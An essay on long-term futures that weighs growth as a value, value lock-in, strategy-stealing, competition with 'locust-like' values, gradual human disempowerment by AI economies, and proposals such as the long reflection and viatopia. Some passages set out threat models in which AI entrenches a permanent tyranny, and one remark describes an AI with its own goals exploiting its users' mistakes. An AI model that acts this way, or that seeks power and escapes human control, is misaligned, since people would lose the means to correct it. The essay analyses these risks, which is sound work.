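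We can test how much we value growth for itself by asking what harm we would accept to get it. If growth is all that matters, you should give a child an hour of toothache in order to fill a galaxy that nobody will ever visit with intricate machinery that keeps growing and feels nothing. Most people would spare the child. Some of them may still feel that the machinery would be nice to have if nobody had to suffer for it, in which case they do value growth for itself, but only slightly.

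Suppose a civilisation grows because its people are miserable and their misery makes them work harder and invent more. Nietzsche's defence of suffering doesn't apply to these people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he denied that suffering is always bad, because it may help a person to grow, and he thought it presumptuous for outsiders to judge what someone's suffering is worth. Many marathon runners would agree, but their suffering makes the runners themselves stronger. In the miserable world, the workers wear out while the civilisation gets stronger.

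The case for growth as an end is strongest when we compare two worlds with the same number of people, who are equally happy for equally long. In one, people go on finding new mathematics and writing new kinds of music. In the other, they repeat what they already know. Many readers will prefer the first. Moore noticed that Spencer's theory similarly implied that if two quantities of life contain equal pleasure, the larger is better. This would make the amount of life matter as well as pleasure, though Spencer had said that pleasure was the ultimate aim.

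The preference depends on what is growing. If people in the first world also repeated what they know, while machines underground built ever more elaborate machines that nobody saw or used, it would be much harder to care about the growth. This suggests that the original attraction was discovery and art. In two other worlds, people might find the same new mathematics at the same speed and be equally happy, but compete for prizes in one and work together in the other. If the competitive world seems no better, rivalry adds no value of its own.

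These are only intuitions, and people's intuitions differ. Sebastian Hagen of SL4, for example, found Bostrom's world of endless work rather attractive. But without a successful argument for the intrinsic claim, its defenders have to rely on intuitions too, and most people's intuitions seem to go against the claim in at least the first two cases.

### What a pluralist can keep

A pluralist, who counts growth as one good among several, has to decide how to combine it with the others. The simplest way is to add them up, but then enough growth can outweigh severe misery. Suppose the miserable world's growth is worth 1 point a century at first and doubles every century, while its misery subtracts a steady 1,000 points a century. After ten centuries, growth is worth 1,024 points, and from then on the miserable world counts as good and keeps getting better. To avoid this, the pluralist can cap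 the value of growth, or count it only as something that enhances happiness.

The table compares these options with two simpler views. A happy world has 100 points of happiness, a miserable one has −100 and an unconscious one has 0. An empty universe scores 0 on every view.

| World | Only growth counts | Only happiness counts | Growth adds 20 points | Growth multiplies happiness by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
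| Unconscious, growing | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Miserable, growing | 1 | −100 | −80 | −120 |
| Happy, growing | 1 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Happy, not growing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If only growth counts, the three growing worlds are equally good, and a happy world that has stopped growing is no better than an empty universe. Few people could accept that. If only happiness counts, the two happy worlds are equally good.

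The happy world that grows is best under both of the pluralist's options. The unconscious civilisation is somewhat better than nothing if points are added, but worthless if they are multiplied. Multiplying fits Moore's idea that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts, since growth might be worth nothing by itself and still improve a happy life. Multiplying also makes growth in a miserable world bad. This seems right if growth means more misery, but harsh if it gives the miserable people something good, such as new music.

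Either way, a pluralist can prefer a future full of discovery to one of contented repetition, even at some loss of happiness. With the numbers in the table, that future would be worth a loss of almost 20 points under the first option and almost 17 under the second. Different people will choose different numbers, and the six arguments give no basis for choosing among them.

A pluralist can also keep a good deal of rivalry. Huddleston says that when he plays squash he wants an opponent close to his own modest level, because an easy win is no fun. The resistance is part of what he wants, but the contest is good for both players, and the loser can play again next week.

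## Does preserving present values require too much control?

Two squash players can keep their rivalry friendly because both accept the rules and either can stop playing. A pluralist who wants competition without its worst results needs rules for whole civilisations, and somebody has to enforce them on competitors who would gain by breaking them. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could do this permanently. But a singleton might be worse than the competition it prevented, because it could protect mistaken values or become a tyranny, and nobody might then be able to correct it.

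### Whose values, and from which year?

In 1700 slavery was legal in much of the world, and hardly anyone thought women should vote. Rulers who made those values permanent would have believed they were protecting civilisation. Some of our own values will probably look as bad in the future, and our treatment of farm animals is a common guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that advanced AI could perpetuate such defects if it doesn't keep learning what people value. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the example of systems built around the values of 2026 and still running in 2050, which would be working against people whose views had changed.

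Writers on the subject call this value lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed a definition broad enough to include societies that keep changing, and the philosopher William MacAskill recommends it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A society can therefore be locked in even if it swings between boom and bust for ever, or if its rulers could change their minds at any time but never will.

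People also disagree about what to preserve. A devout believer and a militant atheist would lock in different values, and each would see the other's choice as a disaster.

Coherent extrapolated volition partly answers these objections. It relies on what people would want if they knew more, so it needn't preserve an error that more knowledge would remove. It acts only where people's wishes agree, and it lets humanity replace it. But someone still has to decide whose wishes count and what counts as thinking better, and those choices may determine much of the result.

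The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, wiser versions of the people alive today might never reach conclusions that their great-grandchildren would find obvious, which may be a deeper problem for Yudkowsky's proposal. The proposal also needs builders who will carry it out honestly when they could give the machine their own goals instead.

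### How a tyranny could become permanent

Past tyrannies ended because tyrants died, heirs disagreed, subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. MacAskill describes how advanced AI could remove each of these causes. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI to enforce the constitution, gives that AI control of robot soldiers and police, and stores copies of it in many places. Later versions of the AI will learn and change, so the government periodically reloads the original to check that the later versions still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

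If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator could also design citizens to love the regime, and would then not need secret police. In dystopian novels, by contrast, the population usually hates the regime in secret.

A regime wouldn't need all of these methods at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Like Moravec's growing culture, a regime that starts out fairly secure and keeps halving its risk of falling will probably last for ever.

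Robin Hanson doubts that any of this is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he pointed out that firms, cities and nations don't have to die of old age, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't have to die of old age either, but it changes and decays. He thought that a permanent takeover would require one AI to leap far ahead of everyone else, which he had long considered improbable, and that even the winner would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

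Firms are a weak comparison because a firm cannot reload its founder and ask whether the present managers still share the founder's aims. But MacAskill's method works only if engineers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend and later confirm that the AI still has it, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers treaties that AI could enforce indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that technologies often become entrenched through sunk costs, habit and small accidents rather than because they are the best available. For example, most of the world's railways still use roughly the track width that some English coal wagons happened to have. Competition can also cause lock-in, so leaving the future to competition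 doesn't guarantee that it will stay open.

### Could good values copy the winning strategy?

If good values could keep their influence in open competition, nobody would need so much power to protect them. The main argument that they could is named after the strategy-stealing proof in game theory, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses has no sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, because an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

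Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI. Suppose an AI with other goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest, split among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so human values should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that such copying is always possible. The groups must gain *flexible* influence, such as money or computing power, because people don't yet know what they will finally want. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to fix human values now.

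Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes, and that an obedient AI will respect those mistakes while an AI with its own goals will take advantage of them. Christiano answered that a sensible user would tell an AI to gain influence she could later use for whatever she wanted, rather than to start a car company. He still worried that many people would hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

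Copying can fail even between perfect strategists if one of them minds losing less than the other does. Suppose Anna and Boris compete for control of the future. Anna values her own victory at 3 and his at 2, because he would keep much of what she likes. Boris values his own victory at 3 and hers at 0. Both value mutual destruction at 0. Anna moves first, and each can pass, surrender or press a button. The button gives whoever presses it a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise destroys them both. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

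If Anna passes, Boris will press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 he expects from passing. Anna can foresee this, so she compares pressing first, which is worth 1.8 to her, with letting him press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering, which is worth 2. She surrenders. She has the same moves as Boris, but she gives in because she finds his victory acceptable and doesn't want to risk destroying everything.

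### The price of a happy payload

Carl Shulman made a more physical argument in 2012, imagining two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. In Hanson's model of colonisation, settlers who stop to enjoy themselves fall behind the frontier. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this by racing as hard as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then starting to make happy lives.

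Their probes have to carry an instruction to do this. But any probe already needs an AI, star maps and a lot of technical knowledge, so the instruction might add only a billionth to its data. Shulman guessed that the extra mass might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, that would make it three or four days late. Error correction would keep the instruction intact on the way. The expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so the race would end before so small a delay mattered.

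Hanson agreed that the plan could work if the settlers had enough foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

### When agreement is no help

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk called *Can goodness compete?* He assumed that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines, but he didn't think human values would necessarily lose as a result. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. AIs could likewise do all the work in service of human values. He asked whether good values might lose even then.

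Carlsmith separated two kinds of contest that he thought Alexander's essay on Moloch had conflated. In the first kind, everyone ends up worse off than necessary. Alexander's polluting fish farmers would all prefer a clean lake, so they would all gain from an enforceable agreement. Arms races are often like this. Carlsmith was optimistic about many of these cases, partly because better technology may help people make promises that others can trust.

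But suppose one of the farmers likes dirty water. The others have nothing to offer him that he would prefer to pollution. Carlsmith called such values "locust-like" when they favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser has reason to join a pact against wasting galaxies, because it wants to turn them into paperclips, but an agent with locust-like values has no such reason, because it wants to burn them.

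His main example was a locust that arrives in a galaxy and burns the whole of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Nobody who had a use for the galaxy would do that. How much the locusts would gain depends heavily on the size of the speed advantage. Suppose a good civilisation and a locust one start in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each galaxy belongs to whoever gets there first, and nobody can travel further than 15 billion light years. If we otherwise ignore the expansion of the universe, the geometry gives these shares:

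| How much slower the good civilisation is | Its share of the reachable galaxies |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion (Shulman's guess) | Half |
| One part in 10,000 | A little over a quarter |
| One part in 100 (Carlsmith's example) | Less than a millionth |

Shulman suggested that the good civilisation could copy the locusts for most of the way, burning only the nearer galaxies. Because much of a sphere's volume lies close to its surface, a civilisation that burned everything in the first 90 per cent of the distance would still have 27 per cent of its galaxies left. It would then have to defend them against neighbours who, as Carlsmith put it, "love to build weapons".

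People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that defence will be easier than attack in space, but he doesn't share their confidence. A commenter on the talk put the probability at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving the locusts completely alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter still wanted serious safeguards for as long as people were unsure which side had the advantage. The 20 per cent figure assumes that a civilisation with good values keeps everything if defence is easier and loses everything if it isn't. But a strong defence doesn't help a civilisation that reaches a galaxy second. If the locusts took half of the unclaimed galaxies even when defence was easier, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent.

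Bad values could have other advantages, several of which Carlsmith listed. Someone who refuses to lie or steal may lose to a rival who will. The most effective strategy might involve tyranny or suffering, and good people would reject it for that reason. They might also have to protect frail biological humans. Some values may be easier to persuade people of, and people who never stop to reflect may get ahead of those who do.

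A mind that doesn't care what its copies will value can also multiply freely, because it doesn't have to keep checking them. Britain's American colonies broke away, but Britain would have had much less influence on the world's languages and laws if it had founded only colonies it was sure it could control.

Carlsmith admitted that his choice of locusts was a little unfair, because some possible values would probably beat ours, but that doesn't mean anyone will ever hold them. When an audience member said that there are no locusts yet, he answered that the pressure is gradual, since anyone who starts to want power for its own sake may gain a small advantage.

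### How bad would a locust world be?

The word "locust" makes such a future sound mindless, and Carlsmith came to regret using it. Successful locusts would probably have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become extremely intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also keep inventing new strategies, which would make their world more like an ecosystem than a galaxy of identical paperclips.

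He was less hopeful about pleasure, and about kindness to anyone too weak to return it. He questioned some people's expectation that beauty will survive because efficient things are beautiful, since he didn't find missiles, for example, especially beautiful. More generally, he worried that if power and goodness differ at all, enough effort aimed at power alone will produce things that are powerful but not good. He thought unrestrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that this was reason enough not to simply let it happen.

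Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would need a lot of constraint, at least on locust-like values. This might mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of mind, or limiting space settlement, reproduction or new technology. He found this frightening, and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who ask for more control imagine the version they would like, but may get a stagnant monopoly or a totalitarian state. Enough control may also be impossible, because selection works at many levels, including among the parts of whatever is in control.

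### Losing influence without a takeover

Someone in the audience asked Carlsmith why he expected competition to wear goodness away, when markets reward firms for giving people what they want. He answered that markets serve whoever has money, so if unconscious machines have most of it, factories will produce for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen on Earth without any AI seizing power. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because they need people's work. In the United States, wages and other pay have stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't. Workers then lose their income and their power to strike. A state that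 lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion to favour still more AI.

People might not notice their disempowerment at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people start out receiving all the income in the economy, and their income grows by 2 per cent a year while total income grows by 20 per cent. After 30 years they are 1.8 times as rich, but they receive less than 1 per cent of total income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford to live.

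People who stop working may not lose their influence, since politicians in democracies court pensioners' votes. But pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work, and nobody has seen a state that doesn't depend on human work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that a loss of influence could be hard to reverse. When institutions only react to the latest crisis, their far-sighted experts leave, and past a certain point rebuilding that expertise costs more than anyone is willing to pay.

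Kulveit and colleagues say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making individual AIs do what their designers intend won't be enough. So people who reject a strong central power because they fear losing control can't assume they will keep control without one.

### Shared laws instead of shared values

Hanson thinks that people worry too much about what future machines will value. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), he pointed out that we live peacefully with foreigners whose tastes and beliefs differ from ours because trade, contracts and treaties work well enough between strangers. He has also compared humans living among far more capable machines to people who retire abroad. Retirees need low prices and protection from thieves, and what the locals believe matters much less to them. If the machines respected property, people with modest savings could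 live comfortably in a very rich economy. Hanson recommends that humans and machines live among each other and share institutions, so that many alliances include both and machines rely on the laws that protect us.

This would require much less control than enforcing a set of values, and it would leave people free to change their minds. Hanson himself pointed out that most of the horses replaced by cars couldn't earn their keep. But horses owned nothing, and he expects people to have savings.

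But machines might not need our kind of law. According to a lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), people value the rule of law partly because they can handle only so much information, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large groups. Agents without those limits have less reason to value it. They would presumably need a way to settle their own disputes, but it might exclude us. Settlers in North America, for example, enforced contracts among themselves while their governments broke treaties with Native Americans.

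Values also matter more than Hanson allows if an AI can care about *us*. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* grants that it matters little whether a stranger enjoys the same things as you, since each of you wants them for yourself. But an AI that wanted you to have good things would be much better for you than one that was only willing to trade.

Laws against theft would not stop a locust from taking every unowned galaxy. Stopping it would require another law about who may claim what, and a way to enforce that law across enormous distances.

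### Many powers within limits

Another possibility is to keep many competing powers but limit what each can do to the others. Assadi distinguishes competition set up for a purpose, such as letting firms compete for customers, from competition that nobody chose. A society that sets up the first kind is still choosing its future. In the book that Hanson reviewed, MacAskill suggested that international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours spreading power among several AI providers and branches of government. The Forethought series also proposes explicitly temporary commitments. For instance, a treaty dividing up the asteroids could expire after 20 years so that a bad division wouldn't last for ever.

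Spreading power makes a single tyranny less likely and lets societies learn from one another's mistakes. But equal powers won't stay equal if one keeps growing faster than the rest, and a body strong enough to hold it back might also be strong enough to impose its own values. Hanson made this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he guessed that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under competition.

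If defence were much easier than attack, small powers could be safe without a regulator. The first division of territory would also be extremely important, because whoever held a star system at the start could keep it indefinitely. That division might happen quickly, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Letting whoever arrived first keep a star system would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest.

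### Time to think

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what is good before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. They call this the long reflection. Proposed lengths range from centuries to perhaps a million years. If the galaxies will be usable for ten billion years, a pause of 10,000 years would use only a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it made the result only slightly better.

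In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson replied that many small, ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that are too difficult to reverse. He argued that preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly objects that creating a world government to protect the reflection would itself be a momentous choice, which people would have to make before they had done the reflecting.

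Supporters can answer that a period of reflection would only need to prevent the few changes that would be impossible to undo even in principle. People could go on inventing things, moving house and changing religion. This makes the proposal much less oppressive, but someone would still have to stop every group that wanted to launch probes early, because otherwise the people who reflected least would reach the stars first.

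MacAskill now prefers a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection is one possible version. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows a good education will keep her options open. A society could similarly aim for things that are useful whatever it later decides, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

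The comparison leaves out competition, since a teenager doesn't have to stop her classmates from taking all the jobs while she studies. MacAskill's provisional list therefore includes the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. He had earlier called this the "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. It is hard to know how firmly to lock them in. Amending the US Constitution requires the agreement of three quarters of the states, which has helped to protect free speech but also helped to protect slavery, which the country abolished only after a civil war.
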